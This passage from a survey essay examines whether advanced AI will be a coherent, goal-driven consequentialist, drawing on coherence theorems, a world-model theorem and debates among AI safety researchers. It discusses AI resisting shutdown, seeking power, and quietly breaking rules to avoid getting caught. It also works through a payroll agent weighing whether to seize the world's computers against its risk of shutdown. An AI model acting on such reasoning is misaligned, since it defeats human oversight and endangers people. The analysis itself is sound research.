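The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who rejects the argument, summarizes it as follows. Unless an agent acts as though it were maximizing expected utility, it is liable to follow dominated strategies. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents won't follow dominated strategies, so they will act as though they were maximizing expected utility. Writers on AI risk have typically inferred from this that such agents will pursue goals, gather resources and resist shutdown.

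### Utility functions over whole histories

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to that last inference because any behaviour maximizes some utility function, provided the function can depend on everything that happens. A robot that only turns on the spot is a perfect maximizer if every history in which it turns has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0. The woman in the taxi can be one too, if her utility function ranks a day of paying taxi drivers above all other days. So we can't infer anything about what an advanced AI system will do from the prediction that it will maximize some utility function.

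*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but argues that he missed an important connection between coherence and goals. One possible connection is simplicity. The two-word goal "give checkmate" explains a chess program's moves in millions of positions, whereas the turning robot's utility function only repeats a description of the robot turning. If a short utility function explains a lot of varied behaviour, we can reasonably say that the system has a goal. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions do not include this condition.

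In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) argued instead that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences it actually has. If the woman in the taxi wants to keep her money, she is incoherent, even if an observer can imagine a woman with different preferences who would enjoy the same day. If Grace is right, Shah's construction doesn't make the woman in the taxi coherent. But Grace's answer makes coherence harder to use as a premise, because an observer has to know what an agent wants before calling it incoherent. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, the arguments apply only to creatures that have preferences of the relevant kind.

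Ngo addressed the dispute between Shah and Yudkowsky in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He concluded that Shah was broadly right, but that the issue was more complicated than Shah had made it out to be. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions of coherence the essay relied on, but he still stood by its overall argument.

A man who buys an umbrella on Monday and sells it at a loss on Wednesday may be incoherent, or he may have learned from a weather forecast that he won't need it. Nobody faces exactly the same choice twice, because by the second time they are older, have a different amount of money and know more. An observer who counts every such difference will never find incoherence, but ignoring them all would make everyone look incoherent, so researchers who measure consistency in people or language models have to decide which differences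 count.

Because utility functions can be defined over histories, coherence also does not imply the exclusivity claim. An agent that gives a very low utility to any history in which it tells a lie is coherent, yet it will refuse to lie even when lying would bring about a better state of affairs. Deriving exclusivity from coherence would require a separate argument that the agent's utilities depend only on how things turn out.

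### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley attacked an earlier step, arguing that none of the theorems AI safety writers had cited establishes the first premise. Savage's theorem derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences, but like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, it has no connection with exploitation. Arguments like the one about the coin do involve a sure loss, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

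Completeness matters most to Thornley. An agent's preferences can be incomplete even if it always chooses something when it has to, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take either, and if you add a dollar to one pot, she will want that one. But if you offer her either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, she may have no preference between them, and adding a dollar to the egg may not give her one. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps has no utility function, because a utility function would have to rank the album above the egg, below it or exactly level with it, and if they were level, the extra dollar would make the agent prefer the egg.

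These gaps seem to allow a money pump. The woman has the egg. A trader offers her the album for it, and she accepts, since she doesn't prefer the egg. He then offers to return the egg if she gives him the album and a dollar. She doesn't prefer the album to having the egg and a dollar less, so she may accept that too. She now has the egg and one dollar less than she started with.

But her preferences don't require her to make both trades, and Thornley offers a rule that prevents it. An agent following the rule never chooses an option it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she won't pay a dollar to get it back. She keeps the album, which she likes no less than anything else on offer.

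Thornley also shows that the rule never requires her to act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance which trades are coming, and she can predict what she will choose later. Suppose she gives up A, knowing that she will then choose between B and C. The rule could force her to act against a preference only if it excluded B as worse than A and left her with C, which she likes less than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, so she would have foreseen that both options were worse and kept A. If she didn't know which trades were coming, she might still lose money, but Thornley would blame her ignorance, not her preferences.

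In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions. Thornley points out that his arguments for the other three assume completeness, so if preferences may have gaps, those arguments lose a premise they need. Gaps are also not obviously a defect that a cleverer mind would outgrow. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) observe that gaps are everywhere in ordinary life and argue for revising decision theory to guide people who have them.

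One commenter replied to Thornley with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a fixed price for moving from any state of the world to any other, and no round trip ever costs it money overall. If it would pay $2 to go from the first state to the second and $3 to go from the second to the third, it must demand payment to go from the third back to the first, because otherwise the round trip would be a money pump. The theorem derives a kind of consistency from the absence of exploitation. Thornley accepted it but noted that it rules out only circles, which is much less than establishing a utility function. The commenter acknowledged that it also assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every move.

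The two agreed about most of the mathematics but disagreed about what counts as a "coherence theorem". The commenter didn't think such theorems could make the case for AI risk by themselves. He thought people also had to argue that an AI system would have goals, and he believed there were plausible arguments for this.

Someone could also defend completeness by pointing to the choices Thornley's rule produces. Once the woman has taken the album and refused the cheaper egg, she chooses like someone who values the album at least as much as the egg. After a long series of trades, a single complete ranking might describe all her choices. That seems right, but the ranking would depend on the order of the offers. If she had started with the album, she might have finished with the egg. Her utility function would summarize her past choices, but nobody could have used it to predict them. This matters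 because a designer might try to build a system with a gap in its preferences between continuing to run and being off, so that a small gain from staying on would give it no reason to resist shutdown.

### The pressure toward coherence

Even if no theorem proves that agents must be coherent, incoherent agents can waste resources. Grace describes three ways this might push AI systems toward consistent goals. An agent may notice that its preferences conflict and revise them, its makers may design or select systems that waste less, or wasteful agents may lose out to competitors.

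The pressure to be coherent depends on how much an agent loses through incoherence in situations it actually faces. The woman with circular preferences loses nothing if there are no taxis. Removing every inconsistency also takes effort that an agent could spend on something else, so a capable agent may reasonably fix the ones that cause large losses and leave the rest.

Riley Harris summarizes Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) as disputing three claims in the argument: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that people can predict what an expected-utility maximizer will do. The third objection would stand even if Omohundro and Yudkowsky had been right about coherence, because someone who knows only that an agent has a utility function can't predict whether it will build hospitals or collect stamps.

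Coherence can also arise without any planning. *Agency and Coherence* describes a population of simple replicators, each with a random set of reflexes that turn one local situation into another. Most sets are incoherent. A replicator might pile up stones, scatter them and pile them up again. Selection can remove the replicators that waste effort this way and leave pseudoconsequentialists, whose reflexes fit together though none of them has ever predicted anything.

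The coherence results thus give modest support to the ability claim, because avoiding a bad sequence of trades often requires an agent to see several steps ahead, and Thornley's rule depends on such foresight. The results give little support to the reliance claim, because an agent's habits can be as coherent as its plans.

### Inferring a world model from choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) start from what an agent can do, without assuming that its preferences are rational. They point out that current AI agents do not satisfy the usual rationality assumptions. They also explain that theorems like Savage's reveal little about what an agent knows, because such a theorem may let an observer assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing about the world.

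The agent acts in a world with a finite number of states. It can always see which state it is in, it can eventually get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action has a given effect never changes. Each goal it is given is a series of steps to complete in order, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal may also offer alternatives, such as either repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

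The proof is a procedure for working out an agent's knowledge from its choices. Suppose a robot often has to push a sticky door that opens on 70 percent of tries. An investigator who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a choice between two goals. One is to press a green button and then have the door open at most 6 times in 10 tries. The other is to press a red button and then have it open more than 6 times. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so it can only pick the more likely result. The chance of at most 6 openings is 35 percent and of more than 6 is 65 percent, so a competent robot presses red.

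The investigator then replaces 6 with 7. Now the chance of at most 7 openings is 62 percent, and the robot presses green. The robot switches from red to green at 7, so the investigator learns that the door opens about 7 times in 10. She never pushed the door or looked inside the robot. Repeating the procedure for every action in every state would give her a complete model of the robot's world.

### The error bound

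A real agent makes mistakes, so it may switch at slightly the wrong number. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is never larger than this:

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here *P* is the true probability that action *a*, taken in state *s*, leads to state *s′*, and *P̂* is the investigator's estimate. The greatest goal depth the agent can handle is *n*, which must be more than 1. The agent's failure rate is *δ*, which means that on every goal up to depth *n*, its probability of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the highest that any agent could achieve. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 percent of the time and *δ* is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72 percent of the time.

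Suppose that an action works half the time, the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and *δ* is 0.1. The largest possible error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.5\times0.5}{100\times0.9}}\approx0.075$$

so the estimate must lie between about 0.43 and 0.57. The same formula gives the results below.

| True probability | Goal depth *n* | Failure rate *δ* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
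| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 10,001 | 0.9 | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may do only a tenth as well as the best possible agent, but if it does that well on goals of depth 10,001, it must still contain a very accurate model. The result in the last row is weaker than it looks, because an error of 0.005 is about five times the true probability. An agent may succeed at most of its goals and still know almost nothing about rare events, some of which, such as an explosion, may matter a lot.

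Richens and colleagues also tried the procedure on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training could handle deeper goals, and their choices yielded more accurate models. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions, but the models' average error was still low. The method's success outside those conditions is encouraging, though a 20-state world is much simpler than an office or a laboratory.

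*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions. Its agents may act partly at random and need not see the whole state of the world. If they act at random, *δ* has to be below one half, because a robot that tossed a coin between the red and green buttons would always do at least half as well as the best robot while knowing nothing about the door. For an action that works half the time, with *δ* at 0.1 and a depth of 101, the guarantee for agents that act partly at random allows an error of about 0.12 instead of 0.075. Cifuentes also proves a version for less general agents that need to handle only goals with two alternatives.

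### Why agents that look one step ahead escape

The bound gives no information about an agent that can handle only goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues found that this isn't just a weakness of their proof, because no procedure can narrow down the probabilities at all for agents that are optimal at goals they must reach immediately after one action.

Suppose the robot wants to be in the next room after a single move. It only needs to know that pushing the door is more likely to work than climbing through the window. It will push the door whether the chances are 70 and 20 percent or 7 and 2 percent, so its choice doesn't reveal those probabilities. For a goal that requires many steps, the robot has to judge how often something will happen over a series of tries and weigh that against an alternative, so the best choice depends on the probabilities themselves.

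### Having a model and using it

The world-model theorem strongly supports the ability claim, at least for the kinds of worlds it describes. If an agent does well at deep and varied goals, its choices must contain accurate information about the consequences of its actions. They must contain more of this information as the goals get deeper or the agent's failure rate falls.

The agent might not use that information. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem establishes that a model exists, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". An astronomer could recover information about the moon from a tide table, even though the table doesn't calculate anything. Similarly, an agent could in principle have a stored response for every goal and situation, and an investigator could extract a model from those responses even if the agent had never made a prediction.

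Such a table would be enormous. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent that can handle them all probably computes many of its responses from something more compact. Gillen and Barnett similarly argue that a research system couldn't store a reply to every obstacle. This is a good reason to expect some planning, but it comes from practical limits on storage and computation, not from the theorem. Richens and colleagues themselves say that slow deliberation isn't necessary in every situation, and that people also handle new tasks by using quick rules of thumb or noticing similarities to old ones.

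The goals in the theorem also come from outside the agent. The robot will bet that the door opens often or that it opens rarely, whichever is more likely to succeed. It passes the test Christiano proposed, of asking a system about Y as well as X, so it shows skill without any sign of wanting one particular result. Richens and colleagues also allow goals that specify actions as well as results, so a robot that follows a recipe step by step is pursuing a goal in their sense.

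## Whether planning displaces rules, habits and character

An agent that refuses to lie can be perfectly coherent, so the exclusivity claim needs other support. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the claim in their 2021 debate, using obedience as an example. Ngo thought a mind whose rough goal was something like obedience was just as plausible as one whose goal was making paperclips. He expected that if developers trained a system on a lot of data that roughly rewarded obedience, obedience would become about as strong in it as the survival instinct is in people. People sometimes act against that instinct, but Ngo considered that level of obedience a good starting point.

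Yudkowsky objected that people have no instinct to maximize genetic fitness, even though natural selection favoured it for millions of years. People instead want various things that used to go along with fitness. He expects hard training for obedience to go wrong in the same way. Ngo answered that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have made them want it.

Language models are better placed than our ancestors in this respect. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that models learn what honesty and helpfulness mean from human writing, early in training. Carlsmith thinks this early understanding makes honesty itself more likely to become one of a model's motives, although a model can understand honesty without being honest.

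### The rulebook

Yudkowsky also argued that if rules worked as well as planning, bureaucracies would be much more efficient than they are. Because the world is complicated, even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour, and a rulebook has to contain all of that behaviour in advance. The stored responses in Gillen and Barnett's report have the same problem. If a courier's best move depends on thirty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the bridge is open, a complete rulebook would have to cover just over a billion combinations. Many of them would call for the same move, so the rulebook could be shortened, but a courier with an address and a map doesn't need one. Yudkowsky thinks people write regulations anyway because they don't trust an official to reason honestly about a goal, so they do the reasoning themselves and give the official the results.

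This is a strong argument against a rulebook that tells the courier what to do at every moment, but a weak one against a rulebook that only forbids a few things. The rule "Never open the parcels" stays short however bad the traffic is, and the courier can still plan any route she likes. Ngo agreed that rules could not simply replace planning. He claimed that a high-level goal could be a rule as naturally as an outcome, and the size of the rulebook doesn't count against that claim.

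Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, read the transcript and defended rules on other grounds. He thinks they are more useful for coordination than for getting the best results. Rule-followers are easier to predict, so people trust them more and willingly accept some loss of competence in return. A client may prefer an accountant who never moves money without a signature to a cleverer one who moves it whenever he thinks she would benefit. Tallinn's argument gives even a thorough consequentialist a reason to follow rules, but only while it needs the trust of people who can choose whether to deal with it.

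### Approval and imitation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, expects powerful AI systems to be ruthless consequentialists unless someone invents a way to prevent it. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he accepts that people who share this view need to explain why neither humans nor language models usually behave that way.

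Byrnes explains the human case by a part of the brain's reward system that he calls Approval Reward. It feels good when a friend seems pleased with you, and the feeling carries over to times when she is absent and you only imagine what she would think. He argues that this is why people take pride in following norms when nobody is watching.

Byrnes thinks Approval Reward also lies behind most human planning. An 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor in 15 years signs up for a chemistry class. She has never been a doctor, so no past reward for being one can have taught her to do this. Byrnes believes such a student is almost always motivated by the pride she feels now in working toward her goal. This is so normal, he says, that people become suspicious when someone takes an unpopular step purely for its distant results. If a woman says she took a highly paid job to give the money away, strangers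 tend to assume she really wanted the salary for herself.

Language models acquire good manners differently, by learning to predict human writing in the first phase of training. Those predictions then become the model's behaviour, so if a person would probably apologize at some point in a conversation, the model apologizes. Byrnes thinks models get nearly all their abilities this way, along with human habits and scruples. People copy each other less automatically. Whether a teenager takes up skateboarding may depend on whether she admires or despises someone who does it.

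Byrnes expects the most powerful future systems to learn mainly from reward, without imitation or anything like Approval Reward. He imagines such a mind watching a man queue for ice cream. It learns that queuing gets people ice cream, but it does not come to feel that queuing is right. If it wants ice cream and can safely push in, it will. Developers could reward it for behaving well, but they can only reward what they notice, so the system may learn to avoid getting caught.

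Approval Reward is a hypothesis, and Byrnes admits that nobody has worked out all the details of how it operates in people. He doesn't expect language models to develop into AI that can do everything humans can, and says he can't judge whether their good behaviour would last if they did. But he worries about the growing use of reinforcement on tasks with checkable answers, because it rewards success however the model achieved it. He cites users' reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat much more than earlier ones.

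If Byrnes is right, whether a mind is ruthless depends on its rewards rather than its capability. Two systems could be equally good at planning, but only one might be ruthless, because their makers had given them different rewards. Highly intelligent people with normal social instincts would be examples of capable minds that are not ruthless.

### Mixed preferences

Byrnes thinks that even a superintelligent system could have a mixture of preferences. He calls a preference consequentialist if it concerns the state of the world after a course of action, usually long after. Other preferences can concern what happens along the way. Suppose a system wants its user to end up with power. It might lock her up somewhere safe, gather as much power as possible for itself, and hand it over to her decades later. If it instead wants her to have power continuously, it can't do that. Byrnes offers this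 as a toy example, not a plan for building safe AI.

Byrnes thinks the system's consequentialist preferences probably won't crowd out the others as it reflects on itself, though he is not certain. In his view, the system itself does all the optimizing, in ways it wants to, but people sometimes talk about "optimization pressure" as if it were an outside force. They also imagine the system following its rules grudgingly while it looks for loopholes, whereas a person who sincerely wants to be a good friend will use all her intelligence and creativity to be one.

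Gillen, who co-wrote the 2024 report on AI research systems, replied that even an enthusiastic rule-follower will look for ways around its rules if it has other goals. It will search for plans that achieve those goals without breaking any rule, and whoever wrote the rules may regard some of those plans as loopholes. He also pointed out that a capable system may build successors. A system that wants more human lives will make sure its successors want this too, whereas one that only objects to committing murder itself may be willing to build something without that objection. He compared such an objection to disgust at picking up insects, which doesn't stop a person from asking someone else to do it.

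Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thought disgust was a poor comparison. He argued that if an employer asks a person of integrity to build an honest successor, that person will try, or at least admit that they won't. He also argued that anyone who could give up a principle but chooses to keep it is already passing it on, because their future self is a kind of successor. Gillen agreed that commitments like these would be enough to preserve a system's principles, but he doubted that anyone knows how to build them so that they survive a large increase in intelligence. Greenblatt was more hopeful that developers could test for them, so long as the system wasn't deceiving its testers, though he still saw a substantial chance of catastrophe.

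Training could also remove mixed preferences. If developers keep selecting whatever earns the most reward, they may get a system that only pursues reward. Byrnes considers this a serious possibility when reward depends only on outward behaviour, as it usually does. He believes that reward in the human brain also depends on what a person is thinking, and he hopes researchers can learn to do something similar with AI.

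Byrnes wrote that Yudkowsky and some others seemed to expect purely consequentialist AI by default. Gillen objected that Yudkowsky had never said this, and that nobody he knew believed rational agents could care only about the distant future. People spend money at theme parks, for example, though they could keep it for almost any later purpose. In his essay on coherent decisions, Yudkowsky assumes what the hospital administrator cares about. He also allows that someone may value the comfortable feeling of certainty when deciding, though he doubts this should count for much when lives are at stake. Byrnes was not convinced, but he added a caveat to his article and stopped making the claim.

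Gillen seems right about that essay. If he is also right about Yudkowsky's views in general, few people defend the strict form of the exclusivity claim, and the real disagreement is about how much influence a system's other preferences will keep.

### Shaped cognition

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, criticized the strict form in "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). He does not dismiss the danger that AI will seek power, but he rejects the argument that it inevitably will. He thinks the argument tacitly assumes that an AI model must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and must pursue it in a clean, consequentialist way. He says Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex. Some readers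 accused him of attacking a position that nobody holds, a charge that *On the adolescence of technology* rejects.

The essay led to an exchange on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality. One commenter argued that instrumental convergence holds whatever AI models are like, and that a system without some tendency to seek power won't be strong enough to do what people want from it. Another replied that having an incentive to do something is different from being moved by that incentive. His example was a programming agent that could improve its chances of finishing some software by taking over the world.

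Suppose the agent cares only about finishing a payroll program. It has a 95 percent chance of doing so, and control of all the world's computers would raise this to 99 percent. If it could seize the computers without any risk, it would do so for the extra four percentage points. If the attempt had a 10 percent chance of getting it shut down, its chance of finishing would fall to 0.9 × 99, or about 89 percent, and it would leave the computers alone. So even an agent with one goal and no scruples behaves well when the risk is high enough.

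The commenter contrasted this with an agent that runs on what he called shaped cognition. Training has given it the habits that produce good code, such as reading the specification, writing tests and fixing whatever fails. If someone asks whether seizing the computers would help, it may correctly answer yes and then go back to its tests. It resembles a person who can find no flaw in an argument for taking over the world and still feels no urge to try. Because the agent has no desire to seize power, it doesn't need a rule against doing so.

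A version of the outcome-revaluation test could help tell the two agents apart. If the customer goes out of business halfway through the project, a planner that cares about useful software will stop, while an agent acting purely from habit will keep fixing bugs. The test would have to use a change the agent had never encountered in training, because an agent can also learn to stop out of habit.

The commenter noted that nobody could have reached the Moon without consequentialist reasoning, although research on expertise suggests that experts in established fields often see the right move without it. He also thought that consequentialist reasoning and shaped cognition were hard to separate, because shaped cognition seems to involve some small-scale planning and planners rely on habit to decide which strategies to consider. Language models seemed to him to run mainly on shaped cognition, so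 he expected them to seek power only if training had shaped them to. He added that he wouldn't want anyone to use this argument to justify the risk of building a very powerful AI.

That caution seems right, because shaped cognition is most plausible for tasks that resemble the agent's training. When something unfamiliar goes wrong, the agent has to plan, as Soares argues. Its habits may or may not keep dangerous options out of the plan.

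### Planning because someone asked

Carlsmith argues that AI systems can carry out long projects for people without having long-term goals of their own. His essay, which he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, is partly a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that an AI with a complicated mix of strange desires will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, and will therefore always want more resources. Carlsmith answers that even an AI with such a desire would act on it only if it outweighed the AI's other motives, just as an employee who could hack her company's payment system would do so only if her desire for the money outweighed her reasons not to.

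Carlsmith would rather have a system that checks whether each action open to it follows the instructions, and refuses to take any that doesn't. A system that instead tried to follow as many instructions as possible over time would resist being switched off, since it couldn't follow any afterwards. The same distinction applies to honesty. If telling one lie today would save an agent from telling five next week, an agent that wants to minimize its lies will tell it, but an agent with a rule against lying will refuse.

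If someone tells such a system to make money over ten years, it plans hard for profit because the instruction requires it. Carlsmith compares the system to a virtuous person who works tirelessly to save children's lives because virtue requires it. The system may then spend nearly all of its time planning, but it still does so because it is following a rule.

One objection is that an agent like this is incoherent. On Monday it cares about not lying on Monday, and on Tuesday it cares about not lying on Tuesday, as if its utility function changed overnight. Carlsmith replies that the coherence theorems don't refer to time, so it isn't clear why they would rule this out. Any losses might also be small. He remarks that people who want to be more successful would often do better to go to the gym or take a public speaking class than to make their preferences more consistent.

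He takes a more practical worry much more seriously. An agent that won't break the law will find it harder to make money, and the better it gets at looking for profit, the more often it will find profitable plans that its rules exclude. One danger is that the agent will find a harmful plan that breaks none of its rules, a possibility he raised in his earlier essay. People in the field call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem.

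The rule may also have the wrong weight. Suppose a sales agent values every $1,000 of profit at 1 and counts a lie as −20. It won't lie to make $5,000, but it will lie to make $50,000. An infinite penalty would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from saying anything to customers. If an ordinary sales pitch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of counting as a lie, the finite penalty reduces the pitch's value by only 0.002, while the infinite penalty outweighs any possible profit. Carlsmith therefore favours finite weights, which developers would have to set high enough to keep the agent from seizing power when a lot is at stake, but low enough that it is still useful.

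Carlsmith also thinks it may be unnatural for a very intelligent mind to accept every restriction people put on it, including being switched off. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work, but still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on that acceptance in systems that are smarter than people and have strange motives.

### Virtue-driven agents

Others have asked whether an AI could act from character. One LessWrong discussion began with an AI that tries to be a good friend. To organize a birthday party, it has to plan backward from the date like any consequentialist, but it does so because a good friend would. The person who proposed the example asked whether such an AI would still try to take over the world.

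One critic doubted that anyone could build it. He argued that consequentialism offers a general recipe for turning intelligence into action, but he had tried hard to find an equivalent for virtue and failed. A programmer could write down what a loyal friend does in every situation, but the work would grow with the number of situations, which is much the same problem that Yudkowsky's rulebook has. Another participant answered that virtue, as Aristotle understood it, includes practical wisdom, which requires understanding consequences. The critic accepted that a virtuous procedure could include predictions but still wanted to know what the procedure was.

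Language models weaken this objection. Their developers have not listed every situation in which a model should be helpful or honest, but Carlsmith observes that the models' good behaviour carries over fairly well to situations unlike those in training. The models do seem to have a procedure for this, though nobody can write it down.

The critic's example, a policy of faithfully passing on information, shows why a virtue can be hard to replace with a goal. If a nurse's goal were to make a chart match her patient's temperature, she could achieve it by writing 37 degrees and then cooling the patient down. An honest nurse writes down what the thermometer shows, but it is difficult to describe this as an outcome without also allowing the other method.

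Another objection was that power helps with virtue too. An AI that wanted to be an equal partner to everyone could take over the world and enforce equality. The reply was that this AI would be trying to maximize virtue, whereas a virtuous agent does the virtuous thing now, even if doing something else could make it more virtuous later. The person who started the discussion thought both kinds of agent were possible and that further argument was needed to show which one training would produce.

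Another difficulty is that the virtuous agent contains a planner, which must reliably serve the agent's character. If developers knew how to make a powerful planner that reliably served a friendly character, they could probably make one that served people directly, and nobody yet knows how to do that. One participant added that gaining a great deal of power may be the easiest way to succeed at hard, open-ended tasks, such as stopping other AI systems from taking over.

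### What competition would select

Amodei's critic on LessWrong thought most of this was beside the point. He granted that someone might build a powerful AI that didn't seek power, but thought someone else could then build a stronger one that did, probably with much less effort. He thought people should study consequentialism where competition is fierce and the winners can win by a lot, and that they can learn little about it from ordinary human failures at planning. The defender of shaped cognition agreed that power-seeking AI systems might be more powerful, but said this was a different argument from the one Amodei had criticized. It is about what reckless people might build, and it could be true even if a very capable mind keeps its rules and habits.

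Byrnes doesn't think competition would produce pure consequentialists either. He expects a single AI system to become dominant, and it would only need to be consequentialist enough to get there first. The mathematician John von Neumann was not a pure consequentialist, but Byrnes is confident that an AI equal to a million very fast copies of him could permanently prevent any rival from appearing. This is a reason to doubt the exclusivity claim, but it is not reassuring.

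If many systems compete for a long time, the result depends on how much the rules hold back those that follow them and on who enforces the rules. Suppose an AI-run business that obeys the law grows by 10 percent a year, and one that breaks the law whenever this is profitable grows by 12 percent. After ten years the law-abiding business is 2.6 times its original size and the lawbreaking one 3.1 times. But suppose the authorities have a 5 percent chance each year of catching the lawbreaking business and closing it down. Its chance of lasting ten years is then about 60 percent, so on average it ends up 1.9 times its original size. Breaking the law produces the larger business on average only if the yearly chance of being caught is below about 1.8 percent.

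Developers and customers also do some of the selecting. Carlsmith expects companies to want systems that follow instructions safely, including instructions to pursue long-term results, and he sees no strong commercial demand for an AI that wants to optimize all future galaxies. Tallinn's point about trust also applies here, since a business may pay more for an agent whose limits it can rely on. But customers can only reward restraint they can check, and if they see only the results, an agent that quietly breaks its rules will look like the better product.

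## Evidence from differences in intelligence among people

If capability makes minds more consequentialist, the most intelligent people should be more consequentialist than other people. This came up briefly in Ngo and Yudkowsky's 2021 debate. Ngo had written that evolution made human brains good at seeking power and bad at scientific research, and Jaan Tallinn suggested that differences between men and women might be relevant evidence. He didn't explain why, but presumably he meant that the sexes are about equally intelligent, so if men seek power more, something other than intelligence must be responsible.

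Yudkowsky replied that a female version of himself would also be trying to save the world or take it over. He said men might do so for other reasons, but "smart men and women follow the same reasoning when they are smart enough". He cited Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, and said there were many others. On this view, people start with different temperaments, but enough intelligence leads them to the same conclusions about what to do. A mind far more intelligent than any person would presumably reach those conclusions too.

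Yudkowsky usually thinks of the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein as very narrow, but in this debate he thought it made a structural difference. He thought an AI system at the lower level, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Later in the debate he said that the oddities of human thinking start to fade as people approach that level. His example was von Neumann, who thought about utility functions and politics when he might have spent all his intelligence on mathematics and science.

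These were remarks in a conversation, and a few names are weak evidence. Von Neumann comes to mind in a discussion of utility functions because he worked on them. Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, turned down the Fields Medal and a million-dollar prize. To find out whether intelligence makes people more consequentialist, researchers have to measure both traits in many people whom they did not choose for their answers.

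### Wanting power and being able to get it

Ngo thought that people want to take over the world mainly because it resembles things they evolved to do, such as taking over a tribe. He thought that emotions and rewards that evolution built into people drive them to pursue goals, and that a mind without them would be much safer and not much worse at recognizing patterns. Yudkowsky replied that evolution wasn't the only reason, and Ngo agreed. Yudkowsky added that ruling out five reasons why something might go wrong doesn't help much if two harder ones remain.

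If Ngo is mostly right, intelligent people who seek power are weak evidence about intelligent machines, because evolution gave these people their wish for status and intelligence only helped them satisfy it. Ngo also warned that people tend to lump abilities together when they don't know how each one works. Yudkowsky agreed and said that someone who had never heard of eyes, ears or the separate brain areas that serve them would assume that any mind that can see can also hear.

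Perelman and people like him are counterexamples to the idea that great intelligence brings a desire for power, but not to the idea that intelligent people plan. Perelman worked for years toward a proof, and he must have chosen many of his steps because of where he thought they would lead.

The people who hold the most power are not the most intelligent either, at least if intelligence means skill with abstract ideas. *the mistake of conflating intelligence*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, points out that physicists do not run the world and that Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. It argues that power comes largely from authority and trust, which get many people to cooperate with you. One reader replied that intelligence might still matter a lot, along with charisma, a taste for risk and the desire for power, and asked whether someone with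 an IQ of 70 could become president. Because power depends on all of these factors, how much of it a person has reveals little about whether intelligence changed what the person wanted.

Ngo also replied that people's goals, moral constraints and willingness to conform differ greatly between cultures, and between cavemen and modern people, so intelligence alone can't determine how consequentialist someone is. Yudkowsky called humans "broken things" and doubted that their peculiarities would appear in AI. Ngo answered that if minds near the human level have so many peculiarities, AI systems only somewhat above that level may have plenty of their own. This seems right for the first such systems, but we can infer little from it about much more capable ones.

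### The two-step task

Psychologists have a more direct way to measure how much people plan when nobody tells them to. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced it in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011). Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, later gave it to almost 2,000 people over the internet. It is a simple gambling game with 200 rounds, and each round goes like this:

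1. The player picks one of two abstract pictures.
2. The left picture leads to a blue screen 70 percent of the time and to an orange screen 30 percent of the time. The right picture does the reverse.
3. The new screen shows two more pictures, and the player picks one.
4. That picture either pays a 25-cent coin or pays nothing. Each picture has its own chance of paying, which drifts slowly between 25 and 75 percent over the course of the game.

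Suppose a player picks the left picture, lands on the orange screen, which is unlikely after that choice, and wins a coin. A model-free learner, which repeats whatever came before a reward, will pick the left picture again. A model-based learner will work out that the right picture is more likely to lead back to the orange screen, and will switch. The two learners also differ when an unlikely screen comes up and the player loses.

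| What happened last round | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
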